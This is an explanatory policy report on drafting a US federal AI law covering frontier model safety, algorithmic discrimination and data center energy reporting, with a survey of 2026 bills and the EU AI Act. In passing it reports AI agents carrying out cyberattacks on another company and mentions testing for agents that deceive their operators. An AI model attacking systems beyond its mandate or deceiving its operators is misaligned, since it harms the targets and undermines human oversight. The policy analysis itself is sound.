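# Drafting a comprehensive US federal AI law: frontier model safety, algorithmic discrimination and energy reporting

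## What a comprehensive federal AI law would be, and where Congress stands

A comprehensive federal AI law would be a single act of Congress that sets binding rules for artificial intelligence across the economy. The United States does not have one. Congress has passed narrow measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. State legislatures have written most of the broader rules, and the president has tried to limit those rules by executive order. In 2026, members of both parties produced bills, drafts and outlines for a national law, but none had been enacted as of early December.

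Leaving child safety aside, a comprehensive federal AI law could cover three subjects. The first is the safety of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more computation than a legal threshold (10²⁶ operations in the main bills). The second is discrimination in automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The third is the energy use, water use and emissions of AI computing. Each subject would normally get its own title, or major division, in the statute.

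### How a federal statute regulates

Congress regulates by passing a statute that creates a duty and names who owes it. For example, a statute could require a company training a very large model to publish its plan for managing dangerous capabilities. An agency then supplies the detail through notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to comment in writing (usually for a month or two), answers the significant comments and issues a final rule, which has the force of law. This process routinely takes more than a year for contentious rules. A company that objects to the final rule can ask a federal court to strike it down, arguing that the agency went beyond the statute or failed to explain its decision.

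So a drafter has to decide what to set in the statute and what to leave to the agency. A number in the statute is certain from the first day, but only Congress can change it. The agency can update a number set by rule as the technology changes, but whoever runs the agency next can also change it for political reasons.

Congress must also decide who can enforce an AI law. Federal agencies can investigate and seek penalties, and many statutes also let state attorneys general sue on behalf of their residents. Congress can also let injured people sue, which is called a private right of action, but negotiators often trade it away. The Youth AI Privacy Act, a Senate bill on minors' use of chatbots, lost its private right of action in committee in August, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (EPIC, 2026), a statement from a privacy group that had endorsed the bill.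 Even a right that survives may be worth little in practice. At a Senate hearing on November 17, the law professor Myriam Gilles warned that suits under a new statute do no good if companies can push them into private arbitration (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

The proposals put duties on different companies, and an ordinary job application involves most of them. Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to sort applicants for cashier jobs. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer. The supermarket, which uses the system on people, is the deployer. A data center operator runs the building and the machines on which the model processes each résumé. If the software rejects a woman because she is 58, the supermarket would be responsible under the discrimination title. If the same model could help someone make a biological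 weapon, the developer would have to address that risk under the safety title. The operator would have to report the electricity and cooling water used under the energy title.

A single company can hold more than one of these roles. Google trains models, runs data centers and hires people, so it would hold all three. A software vendor often sits between the developer and the supermarket, and whether the vendor also counts as a developer depends on how heavily it modified the model. The statute's definitions have to settle that, and a careless definition can leave a duty with a company that lacks the information to meet it.

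The supermarket already has legal duties because many federal laws apply to AI without naming it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, whatever tool the employer uses, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. The Americans with Disabilities Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act apply to automated decisions in their own fields. A lender that refuses credit based on a model's output, for example, must still give the applicant specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs many background checks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices under a 1914 statute, including false claims about what an AI product does. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device, and a data center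 that burns gas on site may need a permit under the Clean Air Act. Existing law offers the most protection when an automated decision harms an identifiable person and the least against the risks of frontier models. No federal statute requires a developer to assess whether a model could help cause mass casualties before releasing it.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

States have passed laws to fill these gaps, so every federal proposal has to specify what happens to those laws. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it, and Congress may also choose to preempt all state law in a field.

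A federal law might require a chatbot to tell users once per conversation that it is not human, while a state law requires a reminder every hour. If the federal law is a floor, the company must still give hourly reminders to users in that state. If it is a ceiling, the company can ignore the state rule. Most bills fall somewhere in between because they include a savings clause, which lists laws that the statute leaves in force. Even a bill that declares a ceiling on its first page can exempt many state laws through this clause.

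The choice has already shaped one bill this year. In June, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee agreed on a children's online safety package that would preempt state law more narrowly, with a floor instead of a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). A ceiling can also be temporary, as in a House AI draft from the same month that would preempt state AI laws for three years.

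### The executive order of December 11, 2025

President Trump tried to get some of the effect of preemption without Congress through his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws risked losing part of their federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for grounds in their existing powers for overriding state rules.

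An executive order binds federal agencies but not states. A state AI law stays in force until it is struck down by a court or preempted by Congress or by an agency using power Congress gave it. The White House in effect conceded this, since the order also told the president's advisers to prepare a legislative proposal for a uniform national framework.

That instruction told the advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or on data center infrastructure (general permitting reforms aside). By contrast, the order singled out Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law as one that might force models to produce false results. A bill covering both discrimination and data centers would therefore combine a subject on which the White House most wanted to eliminate state laws with one on which it was ready to leave them alone.

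### Why child safety has its own track

Bills to protect children from chatbots have gone further in Congress than general AI bills, mostly by a separate route. Part of the reason is that the harm can be tied to identifiable children. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024 at 14, and Adam Raine in April 2025 at 16, in each case after a chatbot encouraged self-harm, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies. Their mothers attended when the Senate Judiciary Committee took up the GUARD Act, a bill on AI companions, on April 30, 2026, and more than 400 parents had written to urge a vote. The committee passed the bill unanimously.

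The chatbot bills also had the benefit of coalitions and draft language from the long fight over social media. And because the White House had exempted child safety from its preemption plans, Congress could advance a chatbot bill without first settling the dispute over state law. Even so, Roll Call reported that in June Senator Marsha Blackburn was working with the White House on a package that would combine her children's safety bill with preemption of some state AI laws.

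In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many chatbot bills merely copy age verification and blanket bans that did little for social media. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August and warned of a patchwork of state laws.

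Among the federal bills, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act has had the biggest vote. The House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29, under a fast procedure that required two-thirds of those voting, or 256 votes. It includes safeguards for minors who use AI chatbots (Stanciuc 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The Senate's rival bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA (S. 1748), cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote on August 5, together with the Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199), the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) and a bill on AI toys (S. 5171) (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). The GUARD Act (S. 3062) would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves, according to Sen. Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s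 GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It went onto the Senate calendar on May 11 to await a floor vote. The SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, went to the Commerce Committee in June. The Senate has also passed an update of the children's privacy law, known as COPPA 2.0, and a bill letting people sue over sexual deepfakes, which the House had not taken up by mid-November. None of these bills had become law by early December.

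Much of the delay comes from disagreement over KOSA's duty of care, which would legally require social media platforms to act to prevent listed harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use and depression. The House bill would instead require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list that includes sexual exploitation, threats of violence, drugs and gambling. Members in each chamber have called the issue a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Critics of the duty of care also object on constitutional grounds that platforms would take down lawful speech to avoid liability. KOSA had 76 co-sponsors in a Senate of 100, but when Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the chamber to pass it by unanimous consent shortly before the election recess, Senator Rand Paul blocked the request with a single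 objection.

Broad support may not be enough to pass an AI law. Large majorities in both chambers backed a bill on children's online safety, but they could not agree on how to word the standard of conduct. Anyone drafting a safety title for frontier developers faces the same choice between a general duty to prevent harm and a list of procedures to follow.

Even if all the children's bills passed, they would also leave out most of what a comprehensive law would cover. The SAFE KIDS Act comes closest in method. It would require risk assessments before a chatbot reaches children and an independent audit every year, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), which relies on the sponsor's summary for these details. But those audits would look at harms to children, so they would not help an adult rejected by a hiring tool,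 cover a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own staff, or address how much electricity or water a data center uses.

### General AI legislation, December 2025 to December 2026

Much of what people call AI legislation in 2026 consists of documents that Congress cannot vote on. A framework outlines what its author wants, and a discussion draft has statutory wording but no bill number. A member must introduce a bill before it goes to committee, where members can amend it and send it to the floor in a session called a markup.

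| Date | Event | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | President Trump signs the order on state AI laws | Executive order |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House publishes its recommendations to Congress | Outline |
| June 4 | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release the Great American AI Act | Discussion draft |
| July 23 | Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill |
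| September | A few senators try for an AI safety deal before the midterms | Talks |
| October 7 | Senator Maria Cantwell releases a framework on catastrophic risks | Outline |
| November 3 | Midterm elections | |
| November 19 | Two further proposals appear in the House | Proposals |
| December 8 | The House and Senate release texts of the annual defense bill | Bill text |

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led both of the summer's House texts. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years. It would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced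 AI. The July bill focuses on the most powerful systems and would require transparency, independent review and incident reporting. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The referral was still the latest action in early September.

Pressure on Congress grew after AI agents belonging to OpenAI carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded by pressing for a September markup and new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). In a September 16 letter announced in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*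 (2026), seven Democrats and three Republicans told House leaders that Congress should respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur." They added that House committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan AI bills to the full House.

On the day of the letter, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development than before but had no quick path to doing so.

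Both October documents came from Democrats. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle much of any AI bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that she released her framework on the same day a House Democrat proposed a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Democrats then made gains in the midterms, so both documents now carry more weight than when they came out.

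After the election, only the lame-duck session remained, the weeks in which the old Congress still sits. The one obvious vehicle for other legislation was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Members try to attach unrelated measures to it because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. In mid-November the Senate's version had a manager's amendment, a bundle of changes put together by the bill's managers. Mollenkamp reported that it included a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the defense bill, in an announcement that mentions neither AI nor online safety. The House released a version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal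 Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill Congress has not passed by then will expire, including the FRONTIER Act, KOSA and the GUARD Act. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text under new numbers, but the 2026 committee votes and the House's 267 votes for the KIDS Act will not carry over.

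## Deciding whether one law should cover all three areas

In the new Congress, sponsors can redraw what each AI bill covers. They could put frontier safety, algorithmic discrimination and energy reporting into one statute with three titles, or write a separate bill for each and let each pass or fail by itself. They have to choose before drafting any duties, because the choice affects which committees handle the text, who has a reason to oppose it, and what supporters can offer in exchange for limits on state law.

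### What the 2026 packages cover

None of the five main federal packages of 2026 fully covers all three areas.

| Package | Frontier safety | Discrimination in automated decisions | Energy, water and emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations (March) | More expertise for national security agencies | None | Protection for household electricity bills; faster permits |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft (March) | Mandatory federal evaluation of advanced systems | Audits for political bias | Operators pay for grid upgrades |
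| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Broad duties on large developers | None | Studies and research prizes |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Broad duties on large developers | None | None |
| Cantwell framework (October) | Federal standards, with an independent audit before release | Human oversight of consequential decisions | None among its six principles |

The White House recommendations would require the least of developers. They call for national security agencies to have the technical skill to understand frontier models, but recommend that Congress not create a new body to regulate AI, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). They would also write into law the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise by large AI companies that households will not pay more for electricity because of data centers. The seven policy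 areas in Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also include copyright, free speech and job training, but not discrimination by automated decisions or public reporting of energy use.

Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her draft two days before the White House document. It has 291 pages and 17 titles, many of them taken from existing bills such as KOSA and the GUARD Act. Its main frontier safety provision would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems for risks such as loss of control. Developers that did not take part could face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Her office's earlier outline, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, also required large frontier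 developers to write plans for managing catastrophic risk, but her March summary does not list that duty.

Blackburn's data center title would require facilities with a power demand of 20 megawatts or more to pay for the new power delivery equipment they need. Running at full load all year, a 20-megawatt facility would use about as much electricity as 16,000 American homes. The title would not require operators to publish their water use or emissions.

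The Great American AI Act draft is nearly as long, at 269 pages, but it covers only one of the three areas in any depth. Most of the rest concerns the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft's energy provisions are a review of liquid cooling in data centers, a report on regulations that hold back AI infrastructure, and prize competitions whose topics include energy efficiency. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced only the safety core of this package, as the FRONTIER Act.

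Senator Cantwell's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, set safety standards for frontier models. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The framework is stricter than a bill Cantwell co-sponsored earlier in the year, which relied on voluntary testing standards. A committee aide said the framework could develop into more than one bill, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

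### Political bias and discrimination

"Bias" in these texts often refers to political viewpoint rather than race, sex or disability. Blackburn's March draft would require annual third-party audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the audits under the heading "Protecting Conservatives." The draft would also restrict federal agencies to buying language models that are truthful and politically neutral.

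In the supermarket example, hiring software that treats Republicans and Democrats alike could pass a political-bias audit while rejecting the 58-year-old applicant because of her age. Existing federal employment law covers age discrimination, but no general federal statute stops a private employer from rejecting her for her politics.

Blackburn's earlier outline called for audits to prevent discrimination "based on protected characteristics, including political affiliation," in fields such as employment and education. That wording could be a starting point for a compromise, since it gives each party the protection it cares about most. But her March summary mentions only political affiliation, which suggests that few of the people whose support she needed backed the broader version.

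The White House recommendations and the House draft of the Great American AI Act raise a different concern, that federal officials might pressure AI companies to suppress or change content. The draft would order a study of such pressure but has no rules on discrimination. In *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, Zweifel-Keegan was not surprised by the omission because the subject had, he wrote, become "anathema" to Republicans, even though a bipartisan House task force had covered it in a report in the previous Congress.

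Cantwell's framework comes closest to a discrimination title because it addresses consequential decisions. However, the protection named in its heading is human oversight of those decisions, which is weaker than a ban on discrimination because a manager could approve every rejection the software recommends and still count as a human overseer.

### The case for one law

The strongest political reason to combine the three areas is that they all depend on the same bargain over state law. Many AI companies want Congress to override state rules, and supporters of regulation can offer that in exchange for federal duties. If Congress grants broad preemption in return for safety rules alone, supporters of discrimination and energy reporting rules will have much less to trade.

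Opponents of state regulation have their own reasons for wanting a single federal law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing. Blackburn, in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, presents her draft as the way to replace the patchwork.

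But even with a single federal statute, companies could still face different state rules. Barnes & Thornburg expects that many state laws on bias audits and algorithmic accountability could survive Blackburn's draft because of its savings clause. Congress can also negotiate preemption one area at a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that Congress should preempt state law only for the specific frontier function it decides to regulate. Under that approach, a safety law would leave state discrimination laws in force, and Congress could negotiate over them later. The Great American AI Act draft is fairly similar, since it would preempt only state laws aimed at the development of models.

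Combining the titles under a single definitions section would also force the drafters to deal with conflicting definitions early. For example, a vendor might retrain an openly available model on hiring records and sell it to employers. One statute might treat the vendor as a developer because it substantially modified the model, while another might use a different test and treat it as a deployer. The vendor could then owe two inconsistent sets of documents about the same software, or the vendor and the original developer could each believe the other was responsible.

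Separate bills can get much of the same benefit by borrowing definitions from existing law. Many AI bills take their definition of artificial intelligence from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Some definitions should also differ between titles. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may be a sensible way to find models that could help someone build a weapon, but a résumé-ranking model that uses a tiny fraction of that computation can still discriminate.

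Supporters of discrimination rules have another reason to want one law, because the rules may never pass on their own. If Republicans will not accept them even in a draft they negotiated with Democrats, a standalone bill has poor prospects. Adding the rules to a popular safety bill might be the only way to pass them. The energy title is in a better position. Progressives were campaigning both against data centers and for safeguards on frontier models, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026), so some of the same people would push for both the energy and safety titles.

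A senator can promote several subjects together without tying them to one vote. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a package of separate bills that included data center accountability and safety testing before release, according to The Framework Podcast (2026). Separate bills also let Congress start with frontier safety, where existing law has its largest gap, though starting there would do little for job applicants who never learn that software rejected them.

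### The case against one law

Adding a subject to a bill usually adds committees with jurisdiction over it. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* reported that Blackburn's draft could fall under several committees. It also found that most of the bills included in the draft had not had a markup in the current Congress. A discrimination title would raise the same jurisdictional problem because, in the House, the Education and Workforce Committee would have an interest in hiring, Financial Services in lending, and Judiciary in civil rights enforcement. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act went to only two committees.

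A broad bill also gives opponents more provisions to object to. AI & Tech Brief calculated in March that Republicans would need at least seven Senate Democrats to pass a national framework. A discrimination title might attract some of those Democrats but lose Republicans, and the sponsors would need to know whether it would gain more votes than it lost. Barnes & Thornburg noted early doubts about whether any coalition could form around Blackburn's mix of subjects.

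Omaar (2026), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, is harsher in *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*. She argues that many of the component bills are bad individually and worse in combination. But she objects mostly to what the components would do, so splitting up the draft would probably not win her support.

Congress sometimes passes large packages after committees work on the parts separately. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 combined subsidies for semiconductor factories with research measures that had moved separately through the House Science Committee. An AI package could follow the same route, with each title going through its own committee before party leaders combined them on the floor. This would partly answer the committee objection, but party leaders would have to want the whole package, and Republican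 leaders have shown no sign of wanting the discrimination title.

People who consider frontier risk urgent worry most about delay. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people following the talks saw only one viable option before 2027, a safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were writing. Cruz said the bill concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection." OpenAI has an interest in a narrow law. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework based on state frontier safety laws, which the largest developers already know.

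The argument that a narrow bill would pass quickly has since weakened. Thune was still working on his bill in October, and neither it nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, adds that the evaluation methods and certified assessors needed for frontier oversight do not yet exist and would take years to develop. If Congress preempted state laws immediately, there could be a period with neither state nor federal rules. So even if a safety bill passed a year before a combined law, it might not protect anyone sooner.

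State experience gives some support to modest bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares frontier safety proposals in several states and finds that those closest to existing industry practice became law while the strictest did not. This shows that stricter duties are harder to pass, but because all the bills are about frontier models, it doesn't show whether covering more subjects also makes a bill harder to pass.

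Whether to combine the bills depends on how much adding the other two titles would reduce a safety bill's chance of passing and how much more urgent safety is, and the two sides disagree about both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safety bill has a 40% chance of passing in the next Congress, an energy bill 15% and a discrimination bill 5%. Separate bills would then enact an average of 0.6 titles (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05). A combined bill with a 25% chance would enact an average of 0.75 (3 × 0.25), so combining them looks better if all three titles matter equally. But if the safety title matters three times as much as each of the others, separate bills score 1.4 (3 × 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05) and the combined bill scores 1.25 (5 × 0.25).

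Finally, a broad law could overload the agency that carries it out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. If Congress also had CAISI audit hiring algorithms and measure cooling water use, the agency would have to divide its staff and money between those tasks and testing whether models can help people make weapons. Even frontier safety needs several kinds of expertise. Cantwell's aide told Roll Call that testing for help with biological weapons might require national security specialists, while outside testers might be better at catching agents that deceive their operators.

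But one statute can assign work to several agencies. Congress could give the hiring rules to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, and the energy reports to the Energy Information Administration, which already collects data on electricity use. This would fit the White House's preference for existing agencies. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for a new federal agency instead, according to Gold. The risk to agency focus would be greatest if a new agency like the one he proposes also took on discrimination and energy.

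### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, was the broadest federal attempt to address AI in a single document. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, to make companies report on the training and safety testing of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also directed agencies to address AI discrimination in hiring, housing, public benefits and criminal justice. Energy had a much smaller part in the order, which directed the Energy Department to report on how AI could improve the electric grid but did not require anyone to disclose how much power AI consumed. Biden addressed power for data centers in a separate order in January 2025.

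President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the permanent reporting rule it had proposed for developers. But CSIS traces the computing thresholds in many US bills to the order, and the AI Safety Institute, which the department had set up after the order, continued under the name CAISI.

When Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order, one signature removed both its safety and civil rights provisions. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so the civil rights provisions may have put the safety provisions at greater risk. But Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, including many on a single subject, so a narrower AI order might not have survived either. The revocation also doesn't show how long a bundled statute would last, because a president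 cannot repeal a statute without Congress.

### The American Privacy Rights Act

Cantwell has already faced a dispute over combining several issues in one bill. In April 2024, when she chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, she and Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired House Energy and Commerce, released the American Privacy Rights Act. Besides general privacy rules, the draft barred companies from using personal data to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. It also required large companies to assess the effects of certain algorithms and let people opt out of some consequential algorithmic decisions.

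A House subcommittee approved the draft in May. In June, House sponsors released a new version without the civil rights section, hoping to gain Republican votes. Civil rights groups that had favored the draft opposed the new version, and dozens of organizations asked the committee to postpone its vote. On June 27, the committee canceled the markup shortly before it was due to start. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

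Dropping the civil rights section therefore lost the bill one group of supporters without winning another. A drafter who adds such a section to trade away later can expect the same reaction. But House Republican leaders also objected to the private right of action, and they might have stopped the bill with or without the civil rights section. An earlier privacy bill kept its civil rights section and cleared the same House committee 53 to 2 in 2022, though it never reached the floor.

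The comparison with an AI law is also imperfect. Civil rights groups had been central to the privacy coalition for years. Many supporters of frontier safety rules care mainly about catastrophic risk and might still support a bill that lost its discrimination title.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union put all three areas into one law, the AI Act, though it covers them very unevenly. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. For the most capable models, Article 51 presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main US threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft or tampering.

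Article 6 and Annex III of the EU AI Act classify many AI systems used in hiring, credit and education as high-risk. Article 10 requires suppliers to examine the systems' training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Article 26 sets duties for organizations that use the systems, including human oversight, and Article 27 requires some of these organizations to assess effects on fundamental rights before using a system.

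The energy provisions are limited by comparison. Article 53 and Annex XI require developers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption, with an exemption for many open models. Developers must give this documentation to regulators on request but do not have to publish it. Article 40 calls for technical standards on reducing energy use. Even the EU's combined law leaves reporting by data center operators to a separate law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, which covers both energy and water.

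Amendments in 2026 delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The dates for the general-purpose model rules did not change.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including systemic risk and energy documentation |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties |
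| August 2, 2027 | The duties extend to models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

The Act shows that one statute can set separate timetables for its parts, so a combined law does not have to delay its safety title until everything else is ready. But enactment does not fully protect the weaker parts. Legislators delayed the Act's rules on hiring and credit by 16 months while the systemic-risk duties went ahead. Congress could likewise pass a discrimination title and later postpone it.

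The EU's experience is much weaker evidence of whether Congress could pass such a law. The European Commission proposed a single text in 2021, and negotiators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. The member states could then adopt it by a qualified majority, which requires 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population. In the US, a minority of senators can block most bills with a filibuster.

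## Writing the safety duties for frontier developers

The FRONTIER Act is the most complete federal text for a safety title. Its duties increase with the developer's size. Every company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report when it releases the model. Larger companies would also have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor, and the largest would need a licensed outside body to check their risk controls throughout the year.

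A drafter could reuse much of this wording, but some definitions have gaps, and the bill's test of whether a developer has reduced risk enough would allow developers to take some very dangerous risks. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The July provisions on what evaluators can see and who assigns them to a developer may therefore change.

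### Which models and companies the bill covers

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 500 trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Computation is only a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet whose capabilities can be tested.

The count includes later fine-tuning, which creates a problem for companies that adapt others' models. Suppose a hospital software firm downloads an open model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and adds 10²² of its own, less than a hundredth of one percent. The total is above the threshold, and the bill does not settle whether the firm has "trained" a frontier model. Congress could avoid the question by counting only the computation the firm adds. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models take a similar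 approach, generally treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The bill then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
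|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report, incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, annual compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

The sponsors present the tiers as a way to spare smaller companies. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), based the tiers on revenue alone. It exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous calendar year and placed those with more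 than $500 million in the large tier. Four hypothetical companies, each of which has trained a frontier model, illustrate the effect of the change.

| Company | Revenue, 36 months | Revenue, last year | AI spending, 36 months | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with no product | $0 | $0 | $3 billion | Exempt | Frontier developer |
| Startup | $200 million | $90 million | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer | Large |
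| Online retailer | $60 billion | $22 billion | $8 billion | Large | Large |
| Leading AI company | $40 billion | $25 billion | $50 billion | Large | Very large |

The July bill covers more companies but requires less of some of them. The June version required every large developer to have an IVO, so the retailer would have needed one. Under the July bill, it would need only the annual compliance audit.

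The research lab is the more worrying case. It has spent $3 billion on AI but has no revenue, so it escapes the large tier, which requires a company to meet both the spending and revenue conditions. It would not have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor, even if its model were the most capable in the world. A revenue condition is meant to protect companies that cannot afford compliance, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can pay an auditor. Congress could drop the revenue condition from the large tier.

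The definition of an affiliate also needs fixing. The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending toward a developer's tier, but its definition, read literally, covers only companies linked through an intermediary. A $100 billion company could therefore train its models in a subsidiary it owns directly, and the parent's revenue would not count. A court might look past the wording, but adding "directly or indirectly," as corporate statutes usually do, would remove the doubt. The bill also numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter, an error to fix before markup.

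A harder dispute concerns who can move the thresholds. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing, revenue and spending figures by regulation but could never lower them. Developers, however, keep getting the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a company could train an equally capable model without owing any duty under the bill. The bill directs the Under Secretary to take these efficiency gains into account, though they are mostly a reason to lower the threshold.

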